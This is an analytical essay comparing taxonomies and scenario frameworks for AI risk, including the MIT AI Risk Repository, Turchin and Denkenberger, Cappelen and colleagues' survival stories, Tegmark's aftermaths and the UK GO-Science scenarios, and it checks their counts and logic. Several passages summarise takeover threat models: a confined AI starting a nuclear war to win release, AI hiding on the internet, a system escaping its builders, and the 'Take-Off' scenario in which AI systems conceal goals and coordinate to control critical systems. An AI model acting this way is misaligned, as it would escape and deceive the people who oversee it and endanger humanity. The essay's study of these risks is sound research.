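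The subdomains also differ in kind. In the journal version, Slattery and colleagues describe the domain codes as classifying risks by their effects. Environmental harm is an effect, but competitive dynamics and lack of transparency are conditions that make other harms more likely. A dangerous capability becomes a harm only when a person or system uses it. The researchers admit that the database doesn't separate instrumental risks, such as a poorly trained system, from the final harms they lead to.

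### Counting mentions

No document covers all 24 subdomains, and the average is 8. The summary of the 2025 paper lists the maximum as 19 (70%), for Gabriel and colleagues. But 19 out of 24 is 79%, and the detailed table lists 19 for Gipiškis and colleagues and 16 for Gabriel and colleagues.

Even the figure of 19 appears to be one too low, since the table marks 20 subdomains for Gipiškis and colleagues. The table's totals seem to omit the column for multi-agent risks, because a report devoted to those risks has a mark in that column but a total of zero. The journal version gives a range of 1 to 20.

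The least common subdomain is AI welfare and rights, which covers possible mistreatment of sentient AI systems. It accounts for under 1% of entries and appears in 3% of documents. The shares of its entries under each causal code are all multiples of a third, so there may be only three entries. Multi-agent risks appeared in 5% of documents in 2025 and 7% in the journal version. Slattery and colleagues call both topics underexplored and hope that future taxonomies will cover them.

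These figures count mentions in taxonomies and don't measure how often a harm happens, how likely it is or how bad it would be. The share of entries is a poor measure even of how much attention a risk gets, because it depends on how finely authors divide a topic. In 2025, multi-agent risks had 3% of the entries and competitive dynamics had 1%, although four times as many documents mentioned competitive dynamics as multi-agent risks.

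The growth of the database shows the same effect. The first 43 documents supplied about 18 entries each, the next 22 supplied 38 each, and the latest nine supplied about 13 each. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced roughly 200 new categories from those nine, but the journal total rose by only 113. A sudden increase in the number of listed risks may just mean that someone added a very detailed taxonomy.

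Some entries also repeat one another. The database includes three taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and Slattery and colleagues describe some of the risks in them as nearly identical. The share of documents depends less on how finely each document divides its risks, but these three taxonomies still count as three documents.

A subdomain can also look neglected because coders had nowhere to record it. The June 2024 version had 23 subdomains, and multi-agent risks became the 24th later. *TASRA* was among the original 43 documents, and its Production Web story depends on interactions among many AI systems. In the 2025 table, *TASRA* is marked for weapons, competitive dynamics, governance failure and lack of robustness, but not for multi-agent risks. Either the coders didn't revisit the older entries, or they thought another subdomain fitted better.

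The counts don't support Slattery and colleagues' claim, in the journal version, that their mapping reveals "safe harbors" for innovation, where risks are well understood and manageable. Frequent mention doesn't show that a risk is either, since half of all taxonomies could list the same danger without anyone knowing how to prevent it.

### The same codes on laws and incidents

Because the codes are public, researchers can apply them to other collections and compare the results. The repository's team did its largest project of this kind with CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes how they classified over 1,000 documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and other governance documents. They recorded the risks each document covers, along with the actors, industries, stages of the AI life cycle, legislative status and types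 of AI system.

Language models classified the documents because no small team could read them all closely. The pilot, which Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, covered more than 950 documents. According to CSET, they first compared five language models with six human reviewers, but on only six documents. Six documents can be enough to expose a bad model, but they are too few to establish how accurate a good one is on unusual legal texts.

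An unofficial summary by learnbydoingwithsteven, in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, adds that the 2026 update replaced a five-point coverage scale with a more reliable three-point one (none, minimal or good). The researchers also changed their instructions to make the models less overconfident. Most of the documents are from the US federal government, so a low score for a risk wouldn't show that lawmakers elsewhere ignore it.

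A governance document can score well on several subdomains, but each entry in the repository has only one. Governance coverage of a subdomain is therefore better compared with the share of taxonomies that mention it than with its share of entries. If most taxonomies mentioned a risk and few governance documents covered it, there might be a gap in regulation, or older laws might already cover the risk. Fraud, for example, was illegal long before AI, and an archive of AI policy might not include the statute.

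The AI Incident Database is a useful third collection, with over 3,000 reports of AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm. The repository includes some evidence from incidents indirectly, because two of its nine newest documents derived their categories from real cases, one from 499 incidents with generative AI and the other from 135 incidents with chatbots. Each category gets one row, regardless of how many incidents it is based on.

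Coding each incident separately would show which of the listed risks have happened. A common type of incident with few entries in the repository would be one the taxonomists had overlooked. A risk with many entries but no incidents is harder to interpret, because the absence of incidents is not evidence that a catastrophe such as human extinction is impossible.

All seven takeover stories in Clarke and Martin's collection involve AI systems that come to act against human interests. The repository's matching subdomain appears in 48% of the taxonomies and accounts for 7% of the entries. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of the taxonomies but isn't central to any of the seven stories. Both emphases are reasonable, because a company that audits a hiring tool and a researcher who studies takeovers need different lists. But a risk missing from one collection may be common in another, so anyone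 who claims that nobody has described a risk needs to say where they looked.

### Paths and good outcomes

Slattery and colleagues state that the database doesn't record how likely or severe risks are, or how they interact. Likelihood and severity matter most for deciding which risks to tackle first, and the researchers recommend further work on both. The missing interactions are the bigger problem for coding scenarios, because separate rows on the competition, overreliance and environmental harm in Production Web wouldn't show how one led to the next.

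The repository excludes good outcomes by design. The researchers define AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with AI, and they discarded entries that didn't fit, such as a category called "governance - regulation" whose source hadn't explained how regulation was a risk.

The causal codes could describe a good future if the word "risk" in their definitions were replaced with "outcome". If an AI system designed to predict the weather also turned out to prevent famines, a coder could record the benefit as caused by AI, unintentional and post-deployment. The domain codes would need much more revision, because nearly all of them name a problem. For example, there is a subdomain for governance failure but none for successful governance.

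## Schemes that add capability level, reach and pathway

An entry in the MIT repository doesn't record how powerful the AI system is, how far the harm spreads or what happens between the cause and the harm. Three other schemes add some of this. Ze Shen Chin gives each risk seven attributes and then draws a path from hazard to harm. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger order catastrophes by the power of the AI involved. Kyle Kilian and two colleagues describe AI development and the world around it with 14 variables and ask experts to rate the values.

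### Seven attributes for six risks

Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, which the MIT AI Risk Repository added in December 2025, covers six classes of risk. They are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental harm and geopolitical conflict. The unit of coding is the whole class, and these are the codes for two of them in the paper's summary table:

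| Attribute | Permitted values | CBRN weapons | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional; unintentional | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | Competent (AI succeeds at something people don't want); incompetent (it fails at something they do want) | Competent | Competent |
| Entity | Humans; AI; a combination | Humans | Variable |
| Polarity | Single-agent; multi-agent (the harm comes from interactions, not from one agent) | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
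| Linearity | Linear; non-linear (the path includes feedback loops or cascades) | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Internalized (harm stays mostly with those involved in the activity); externalized (it spills over to others) | Internalized | Internalized |
| Order | First-order; second-order (an unintended consequence of an earlier effect) | First-order | First-order |

The last three attributes are easy to confuse. Mass unemployment caused by AI is a first-order effect, and political breakdown in response to it is second-order. Carbon emissions from data centres are also first-order, but they are externalized because they harm people outside the AI industry. A path is non-linear if, for example, a minor disruption to a supply chain sets off feedback loops that cause the whole chain to fail.

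Chin uses "variable" for attributes that aren't specifically relevant to a risk. But for cyberattacks, a "variable" entity seems to mean that either people or AI systems could carry out the attack. This residual value therefore has two meanings, much like the repository's "other". In the main text, Chin also codes competency and order as variable for gradual loss of control, which contradicts the summary table.

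Reach is the least convincing attribute. Chin codes CBRN attacks and sudden loss of control as internalized, although most victims of an engineered pandemic would have had no part in making the pathogen, and the example of sudden loss of control ends in human extinction. Perhaps Chin counts the targets of an attack as directly involved, but the paper doesn't state this rule.

Some of the risks also share codes. A cyberattack by people has the same seven values as a CBRN attack, and a cyberattack that an AI system launches by itself has the same seven as an intentional, sudden loss of control. This matters less for Chin's purpose, which is to match each value with precautions. For instance, companies can check who their customers are to prevent both cyberattacks by people and CBRN attacks. But a researcher who wants to tell scenarios apart needs more than the attributes.

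### What the path adds

For each risk, Chin names a hazard, an event that releases it and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of one example scenario. In the biological example, the hazard is an AI tool for designing biological agents. Someone malicious uses it to design, produce and release a pathogen, which causes a pandemic. The cyber example starts with a model that is good at hacking and ends with damage to critical infrastructure or an international conflict.

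The paths show where people could intervene, even when two scenarios have nearly identical codes. Developers could limit both tools before release, but afterwards better pandemic control would be needed for one danger and stronger computer security for the other. For gradual loss of control, most precautions come late on the path because the hazard is AI with general capabilities, which people want. For sudden loss of control, most come early because little would help once a misaligned superintelligence existed.

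The sequence of hazard, event and consequence suits an attack better than a slow decline. Chin acknowledges that environmental harm has no single triggering event, and writes that any event could trigger a geopolitical conflict. For gradual loss of control, the "event" is the displacement of human labour, which could take decades. WFLL 1 would be hard to fit into this sequence because it also describes a slow decline.

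*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) sets a more demanding standard for such a path. A well-formed scenario should state the initial hazard, the conditions it depends on, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where safeguards may succeed or fail, and the final harm. Recording where safeguards may succeed is particularly useful for coding futures, because a story can follow the same path as a catastrophe until a safeguard holds, whereas Chin's examples always continue to the harm.

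### Catastrophes ordered by AI power

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018) sorts scenarios that lead to human extinction or the end of civilisation. Its first variable is the AI's power, which has three levels divided into eight stages.

| Level | Stages | Example of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Current systems; robots with limited language and other skills | Swarms of small drones hunt people |
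| Young AI | Human-level; turning against its creators; still confined; hidden on the internet | A confined system starts a nuclear war so that its operators will release it to help them |
| Mature AI | In control of Earth; spread across the galaxy | The system that runs all infrastructure stops working |

Turchin and Denkenberger's main addition is young AI, which is slightly more capable than people and already improving itself, but which its owners could still switch off and rivals could overtake. They argue that at this stage a paperclip maximiser and a benevolent system would behave almost identically, because neither has had time to pursue its final goal. A young system may also be more violent than a mature one, because it might have to provoke a nuclear war or build a simple bioweapon to take over, whereas a system with advanced nanotechnology could probably do so without killing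 anyone. A coder who recorded only the system's goals would miss this difference between young and mature systems.

The second variable is agency, meaning whose actions or failures cause the catastrophe. It has ten values, including human error, terrorism, misaligned AI, AI that serves malevolent people and interactions among many agents. Another value, "AI non-existence", covers disasters that happen because nobody built an AI system that could have prevented them.

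Eight stages and ten kinds of agency make 80 cells, of which about a third contain an example. Turchin and Denkenberger say the classification helped them identify risks that others overlook. They call several scenarios new or underexplored, without always separating the two:

- bioterrorists who use narrow AI
- computer viruses with narrow AI that attack hardware around the world
- young AI
- wars between AI systems, including benevolent ones
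- a mature AI that halts because of a technical fault or a philosophical problem, such as concluding that its goals are arbitrary

They probably didn't find these by looking at empty cells, since they never discuss the empty cells or separate impossible combinations from neglected ones. The table contains only "iconic examples", so a blank doesn't mean that no story exists. They also credit older sources for some of the ideas, tracing the halting problem to Alan Turing's work in 1937, for example, and taking the term "philosophical landmines" from a 2013 forum post.

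War between two benevolent systems is the clearest case against the empty-cell explanation. The table has no value for benevolent AI, so this scenario would go under interactions among many agents. The mature-level cell for those interactions already contains a cold war between two AI systems, so anyone who searched only the empty cells would have missed the benevolent scenario.

The stages probably helped more. Dividing the rise of a superintelligent system into steps raises the question of what it could do while confined or hidden, and continuing the scale past the takeover leaves room for later failures. The bioterrorism scenario is the most likely to have been discovered from a single cell, since it combines narrow AI with terrorism, but the paper doesn't describe how it was found.

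Turchin and Denkenberger also come close to the story missing from Clarke and Martin's takeover grid, which appeared three years later. They assume that about 100 teams are trying to build human-level AI and that their successes will be spread evenly over two years:

730 days ÷ 100 teams ≈ 7 days between successes

A week may be too short for the first system to gain a decisive lead, so several could become superintelligent at once and fight. This would be a fast takeover with many systems. The scenario doesn't quite fill the empty cell because it doesn't specify the type of misalignment, but it gives some reason to doubt that the combination was neglected. The figures for teams and timing are rough guesses.

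Turchin and Denkenberger don't apply the scheme's limits consistently. They exclude technological unemployment, yet list "AI-driven unemployment" as an example in the table. In another scenario, an AI system leaves for space and prevents people from building a rival, while life on Earth continues much as it does now. They include this scenario because the system's engineering projects might later destroy Earth. If the projects didn't, people would survive, and the scheme has no variable to record survival.

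### Fourteen variables and four futures

In *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) aim to compare whole futures. They start by classifying risks as misuse, accidents or structural risks, largely following Zwetsloot and Dafoe, and add a fourth class, agential risks, in which AI systems pursue harmful goals of their own.

Their framework splits these classes across two variables. "Dominant risk" has three values (misuse, failures and structural), and power-seeking AI appears under a separate variable for technical safety risks. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) later developed the structural class with ideas from research on complex systems.

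The framework has 14 variables, of which four have four values and ten have three. They cover the technology, such as how fast it advances, the competition around it, and the technical and political means of controlling it. The number of possible combinations is:

4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544

(Kilian and colleagues refer to 47 values throughout, but they list 46, which is also the number behind this total.)

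They then asked people to rate each value by its likelihood and its impact on society and security. They received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact, which many respondents found harder to judge. The respondents came from AI companies, universities, defence and intelligence, and online forums about AI alignment, and reported their own level of expertise. These are some of the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100:

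| Value | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 88 | 45 |
| AI arms race | 86 | 67 |
| AI systems that seek influence | 84 | 65 |
| Advanced AI in under 20 years | 78 | 42 |
| Advanced AI in 20 to 40 years | 59 | 66 |
| Advanced AI in over 40 years | 34 | 43 |
| International cooperation | 13 | 37 |

The likelihood ratings are not probabilities, although Kilian and colleagues sometimes write them as percentages. Respondents rated each value separately, so the ratings for the three timelines add up to 151 rather than 100. Most respondents seem to have taken "impact" to mean harm. They gave cooperation 13 and strong international governance 15, although either could change the future enormously. A very good development would therefore score low, as would one that hardly mattered. The ratings are also old, since the first version of the paper appeared in November 2022.

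The 2026 expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* has stronger data on severity. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions. For each risk, they spread probabilities over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, participants expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponization. Both surveys suggest that experts worry about competition, though the other survey asked about features of possible futures rather than risks.

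To turn their ratings into futures, Kilian and colleagues combined the values in pairs, averaged the ratings of each pair and used a clustering algorithm to sort the pairs into four groups. They wrote one future for each group:

- Balancing Act: countries turn inward, AI companies lose their dominance, and advanced AI takes more than 40 years.
- Accelerating Change: large technology companies gain power over governments, and AI advances faster than institutions can adapt.
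- Shadow Intelligent Networks: many limited AI agents interact across networks and become hard to control.
- Emergence: an arms race leads to a fast takeoff in a non-Western country within 20 years.

Averaging the ratings is a weak way to estimate how likely a combination is. Human-level AI has a likelihood rating of 51 and a competitive takeoff has 55, so the pair gets 53. But two things can't be more likely to happen together than the less likely one is on its own. If the ratings were probabilities and the two were independent, the chance of both would be about 28%.

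Clustering by score also tends to group alarming values together. Of the four futures, the only one with a fast takeoff takes place in an arms race, so none shows a fast takeoff in which countries cooperate. The framework allows that combination, but the procedure for choosing stories left it out.

### The AI, the path and the surrounding world

The three schemes record quite different parts of a scenario.

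| Scheme | The AI or people causing the harm | The path | The surrounding world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chin | Intent, competency, entity, polarity | Linearity, order | Reach |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | AI power, agency | None | None |
| Kilian and colleagues | Capability, technical approach, technical safety risk, safety methods | Takeoff speed, timeline, cause of acceleration | Spread of the technology, competition, dominant risk, developer, region, international and corporate governance |

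Some variables could go in another column. Turchin and Denkenberger treat AI power partly as a measure of time, and one of their values for agency includes arms races. Even so, only Kilian and colleagues describe the surrounding world in any detail. A coder could use their values to record that countries cooperate and companies follow strong safety standards, which most risk taxonomies can't represent. But none of the 14 variables covers how people live at the end of a scenario.

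The path variables record the speed or shape of a path but not its steps. Of the three schemes, only Chin's shows events in order, and it does so in flowcharts that are separate from the codes.

### Why 15 million cells are not 15 million futures

Adding variables creates more cells, but many of the new cells may be impossible or redundant. In Kilian and colleagues' framework, low capability means that AI systems improve only marginally. Three of the four values for takeoff speed involve rapid progress, so they contradict low capability. These three contradictory pairs alone make up 3/16 of all combinations, or about 2.8 million.

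Kilian and colleagues checked for inconsistent pairs of values and report that 1,120 pairs remained. But 46 values spread over 14 variables allow only 981 pairs before any are removed. The appendix also lists three superintelligence scenarios, and counting them as a fifteenth variable raises the maximum to 1,119. If that explains the figure, they removed few or no pairs as contradictory.

Correlated variables cause a less obvious problem, because every combination remains possible. Suppose a researcher codes 100 invented stories by takeoff speed and by when advanced AI arrives:

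| | Arrives early | Arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 45 | 5 |
| Slow takeoff | 5 | 45 |

All four cells contain stories, but someone who knows the speed can guess the timing correctly 90% of the time. To measure the overlap, the researcher can draw a story at random, put it back and draw again. The chance that both draws come from the same cell is:

0.45² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.45² = 0.41

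If the variables were unrelated and each cell held 25 stories, the chance would be 0.25. A scheme with about 2.4 equally full cells would give a chance of 0.41 (1 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 2.4), so the four cells provide little more variety than two equally full cells would.

The exaggeration grows quickly as a scheme adds variables. Seven unrelated pairs like this one would make 14 variables and 4⁷ = 16,384 cells, but only about 500 effective cells.

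The same calculation isn't possible for the 14 variables of Kilian and colleagues. The paper reports correlations as high as 0.994, between dominant risk and technical safety risk, but these come from respondents' ratings, averaged over the values of each variable. They measure how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. To find out how often two values appear in the same story, a researcher would have to code a collection of stories.

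Merging correlated variables would make the count more accurate, but it would also hide the ten stories that don't fit the correlation. Keeping takeoff speed and timing separate helps in looking for neglected futures, because few authors write about a fast takeoff that arrives late.

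## Schemes that include survival and good outcomes

A coder using Kilian and colleagues' 14 variables can record that countries cooperate, but not whether this makes anyone better off. Other classifications include futures that go well or at least avoid disaster, and one of these classifications starts from an argument that AI will destroy humanity.

### Four ways for the argument to fail

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues set out an argument with two premises:

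1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

If both premises are true, AI systems will destroy humanity. So if humanity survives, at least one must be false, and the paper describes two ways for each to fail.

| Survival story | False premise | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
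| Technical plateau | First | Scientific barriers keep AI too weak | AI is improving fast and attracts talent and money | Very little |
| Cultural plateau | First | Humanity bans the research | Developers are in a race that nobody can stop alone | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | Second | The systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity | Scarce resources and human attempts at control create conflict | Create conditions in which AI systems are happy to coexist |
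| Oversight | Second | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Ever more powerful systems need ever more reliable safeguards | Prevent accidents and monitor systems closely |

"Extremely powerful" AI is capable of threatening humanity's survival. It need not be superintelligent, since millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy could be enough. Survival means lasting for a few thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues define destruction to include near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can't make meaningful choices. They don't include a world in which AI systems govern but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

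They also use the stories to estimate the probability of destruction. Each story is a layer of protection, and AI destroys humanity only if all four fail:

P(destruction) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

Here p₁ is the chance that the first layer holds, and each later p is the chance that its layer holds if all the earlier ones have failed. If every p is 50%, the result is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. For the result to be below 1%, every p would have to be above 68%, or a single one above 99%. This fits the paper's conclusion that anyone who rules out a significant risk must be unreasonably confident in some survival story.

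The layers can overlap, though. Humanity might ban research that would have failed anyway, which makes the story both a technical and a cultural plateau. Cappelen and colleagues note that this doesn't affect the probability, because they always assume that the earlier layers have failed. A coder still has to choose one, and few authors will mention whether the banned research would have worked. Coding the ban is probably best, because that is what happens in the story.

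The code records why destruction didn't happen. It records nothing about how destruction would have happened, which the paper deliberately sets aside, and little about the end state. For example, a cultural plateau could follow a long moral debate, like the one that ended chattel slavery, or it could come from leaders who ban AI because it threatens their own power. Both futures get the same code, although people might live very differently in them.

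### A fifth story

The philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out that the four stories don't easily cover a future in which people survive alongside powerful AI systems because aligned systems keep misaligned ones in check. Oversight is the closest fit, but in that story people detect and disable the dangerous systems. Cappelen and colleagues accepted Dung's scenario as a fifth survival story.

The scheme can miss a story like this even though the argument is valid. Every way to survive requires at least one premise to be false, but a premise could be false for reasons other than the two listed for it. Dung concluded that the method gives only an upper bound on the risk, because humanity might survive in ways that nobody has listed.

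Cappelen and colleagues agreed in principle but doubted that the overestimate is large. They compared the problem to predicting whether a friend will come to a party, where someone who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has covered most of the reasons for staying away. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people have plenty of experience of friends missing parties but none of a civilisation surviving extremely powerful AI.

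Their reply also includes a simple model of why the number of systems matters. Suppose each system has a 60% chance of being aligned. With one system, humanity has a 60% chance of keeping everything and a 40% chance of losing everything. With many systems that bargain peacefully, about 60% are aligned and control about 60% of the resources, so humanity survives with a large share. This advantage shrinks or disappears if the systems fight, if misaligned ones can easily kill everyone, or if alignment makes a system less capable.

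### Dangers that don't need powerful AI

Vredenburgh (2025) argues in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* that the model overlooks accumulative risk, which Kasirzadeh contrasts with decisive risk. Limited AI systems throughout politics, the economy and the armed forces could gradually make all three more fragile. People could keep deploying existing systems even if a technical plateau stopped AI from getting more powerful, so humanity might not be safe in the first survival story.

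The objection also affects the cultural plateau, which Cappelen and colleagues think is more likely to come from accidents than from reflection. Vredenburgh draws a comparison with banking. During decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Individual failures didn't lead to stricter rules, so the system seemed robust until reserves had fallen too low. If AI weakens society in the same way, there may be no accident to warn people before it collapses. Vredenburgh suggests testing how well institutions would withstand shocks, as central banks now do.

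Cappelen and colleagues reply that their long time frame already covers slow dangers. If fairly weak AI systems led to human extinction over hundreds of years, they would still have been powerful enough to destroy humanity, so the scenario would not count as a technical plateau.

This makes the model consistent, but it changes what someone has to show to argue for a technical plateau. The usual evidence, that AI can't plan well or will run out of training data, doesn't show that society can withstand the AI it already has. The reply also makes the code depend on events that a story may not describe. If progress stops in 2035 and the story ends in 2050, the scenario looks like a technical plateau, but a sequel in which society collapses in 2300 would change its code.

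Vredenburgh also criticizes the definition of destruction for leaving out wellbeing, since competition with AI for resources could make people's lives so bad that the outcome is on a par with extinction. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge the omission but doubt that such a future is likely. They ask why AI systems that wanted resources enough to push people down to subsistence would stop there.

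That is a good answer for AI systems that only seek resources, but a system with other goals could have a reason to keep people alive in misery. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes an example among its end states.

### Tegmark's twelve aftermaths

Tegmark, a physicist, describes twelve scenarios for what might happen over the next 10,000 years, after the race to build human-level AI. He chose them to span the range of possibilities and says the list isn't exhaustive.

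| Scenario | What the world is like |
|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | People, cyborgs, uploads (minds copied into computers) and superintelligent systems coexist under property rights |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI system enforces strict rules, and most people approve |
| Egalitarian utopia | People, cyborgs and uploads share everything and have a guaranteed income |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligent system interferes only to prevent the creation of another |
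| Protector god | A hidden AI system makes people happier but lets them feel in control |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligent system and use what it invents |
| Conquerors | AI gets rid of everyone |
| Descendants | AI replaces people, who regard it as their worthy heir |
| Zookeeper | An AI system keeps some people, who feel like zoo animals |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research |
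| Reversion | Society returns to a life without modern technology |
| Self-destruction | Humanity dies out for other reasons before superintelligence exists |

The zookeeper scenario fits Cappelen and colleagues' model poorly because its people survive but lament their fate. Self-destruction also fits poorly, because humanity doesn't survive even though the model's first premise, that AI becomes powerful, is false.

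Tegmark introduces the scenarios with seven questions about what sort of future readers want. The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Survey* put several of them to the public. They are questions about preferences, but they also work as variables. Here are three of the scenarios, coded from his descriptions:

| Question | Libertarian utopia | Protector god | Enslaved god |
|---|---|---|---|
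| Does superintelligence exist? | Yes, many systems | Yes, one system | Yes, one system |
| Do humans still exist, or has something replaced or transformed them? | They exist, alongside cyborgs and uploads | They exist | They exist |
| Are humans or machines in control? | Mostly machines | The machine, though people feel in control | Humans |
| Are the AI systems conscious? | Probably some | Unspecified | Could be either |
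| Does anyone promote happiness or prevent suffering? | No | Yes, but the AI permits some suffering to stay hidden | Depends on the controllers |
| Does life spread into the cosmos? | Yes | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Does civilisation strive for a greater purpose? | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |

Coders should answer the question about control according to what the author presents as true, not what the characters believe. In Tegmark's protector god scenario, people make most of their own decisions and many doubt that the AI exists, so a coder who recorded their beliefs would put humans in control. But Tegmark suggests that if Hitler had lived in that world, the AI might have arranged for him to die of a stroke.

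The enslaved god scenario, by contrast, has a clear control code but an unclear outcome. The controllers could end disease and poverty, or they could enslave other people and make everyone treat them like gods. Tegmark deliberately includes both under one name. A researcher counting good futures would have to split the scenario in two. The fifth question doesn't separate the two versions, because it covers what a civilisation tries to achieve, not how well it succeeds.

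The questions cover only the end state. In the book's running story, a team called the Omegas builds a superintelligent system named Prometheus, which could lead to several of the scenarios. The outcome is "enslaved god" if Prometheus never escapes, and "benevolent dictator" if the team teaches it to want a flourishing human society and then hands over control. If Prometheus later hides and erases people's knowledge of it, the outcome becomes "protector god".

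The codes also omit how harm occurs. In the conquerors scenario, Tegmark writes that the AI might kill humans because it sees them as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and that it would probably use a method they wouldn't understand. That is a reasonable assumption if the AI is vastly more intelligent than people, but it leaves a coder unable to record the steps between the takeover and the deaths.

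His long time frame affects which futures he includes. He thinks a world where rival groups each control their own superintelligent system would be unstable, because the group with the stronger system might strike first, so he discusses the enslaved god only with a single system. Many people might still live for decades in the unstable world, but someone working only from his list would not think to look for it.

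### Control, wellbeing and hope

Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a more recent map, places 26 possible outcomes by how much control people keep and how much wellbeing results. It can therefore place the good and bad versions of the enslaved god scenario in different positions, even though people control the AI in both. Readers can also overlay eight routes to an AI takeover, which are kept separate from the outcomes. Globaia points out that most of the scenarios involve surrendering control, but that proportion is not evidence that such futures are more likely.

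Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal took their categories from existing works. For *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), they surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and grouped what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: people live much longer | Inhumanity: they lose their identity |
| Ease: nobody has to work | Obsolescence: people become redundant |
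| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

These pairs give good and bad outcomes equal space, which is rare. But they classify themes, so a coder can find several hopes and fears in a story without learning which ones come true by the end. "Uprising" covers both sudden and slow revolts, so the pairs also don't record the path or how the harm occurs. And an outcome that one person hopes for, most obviously dominance, can be a disaster for someone else.

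### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), comes closest to the table of variables needed to look for gaps. Its scenarios, which civil servants use to test policies, are built from five "critical uncertainties", or important factors that are hard to predict: capability, access to AI, safety, level of use and global cooperation.

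Each of the five uncertainties had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. According to GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the team tested each outcome against every other and eliminated combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. This is efficient because each incompatible pair rules out a quarter of the combinations. If extremely capable AI and very low use couldn't occur together, for example, eight of the 32 would disappear. Thirteen combinations remained after the tests, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

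The team then scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. "AI 'Wild West'", in which many actors run moderately capable systems, has a 3 for both capability and use, so it no longer exactly matches any of the 32 combinations of extremes.

GO-Science deliberately left largely good futures out of its five scenarios. The scenarios exclude new action by the UK government so that officials can use them to test their own ideas, and most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action. Excluding such action makes sense for testing policies, but it means that the absence of good futures from the set is not evidence that they are implausible.

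The 2026 edition has six uncertainties and adds a more favourable scenario, "Augmented Growth", to balance the others. The table gives the ends of each scale and the scores for three of the five new scenarios.

| Uncertainty | A score of 1 | A score of 5 | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress slows | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything | 1 | 1 | 3 |
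| Distribution and access | A few companies and countries monopolise the best AI | Many compete, and everyone has access | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Security | AI often evades control, and misuse is severe | AI behaves as intended, and misuse is less severe | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Adoption | People limit AI's tasks and autonomy | AI is everywhere and has great autonomy | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | AI mostly helps workers | AI mostly replaces them | 1 | 3 | 2 |
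| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to conflict | Countries agree on shared standards | 3 | 2 | 5 |

(The descriptions of the charts differ slightly from these scores, which come from the headings of each scenario. Slow Burn's security, for instance, is "around 5" in its chart.)

GO-Science separated labour displacement from the variable for use, which used to include it, so that how widely people use AI wouldn't be confused with its effect on jobs. This helps distinguish a fourth scenario, "Transformation Economy", from Augmented Growth. The two have the same capability score, and Transformation Economy's adoption score is only one point higher, at 5, but its displacement score is 4 instead of 2. Unemployment stays stable in Augmented Growth but reaches recession levels in Transformation Economy, where only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones.

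Two other variables could be treated the same way. Security covers both AI systems escaping control and people misusing them, so a score of 3 could mean a moderate amount of both or a lot of one and little of the other. This makes the score a poor guide to how harm occurs. Distribution combines market concentration with affordability. Transformation Economy gets a 1 because two American companies dominate, even though AI is affordable for most purposes.

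The scale is also relative. A capability score of 1 still means AI much more capable than the systems of 2026, so it isn't comparable with a 1 in the earlier edition. Clarke and Martin's definition of a fast takeover has the same weakness.

In the 2024 set, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" had the highest capability score but only a 2 for use. The 2026 edition has no such combination, as its scenarios with more capable AI all have widespread adoption. GO-Science generally assumes that better AI leads to more use, though it acknowledges that laws, culture or restricted access could keep adoption low. A future with highly capable but little-used AI is plausible, and officials could easily overlook it if they used only the latest scenarios.

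The scores describe the world in 2030, and the narratives describe how it got there, including some dated events such as a market correction in 2028. Each narrative also has a short outlook to 2040. In the most dangerous scenario, "Take-Off", AI systems have concealed goals that they acquired in training. By 2030 they have significant control over critical systems and can coordinate to pursue those goals. The main story ends in 2030, before any catastrophe, so the scenario's scores can't show whether people regain control.

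## The same six futures coded under every scheme

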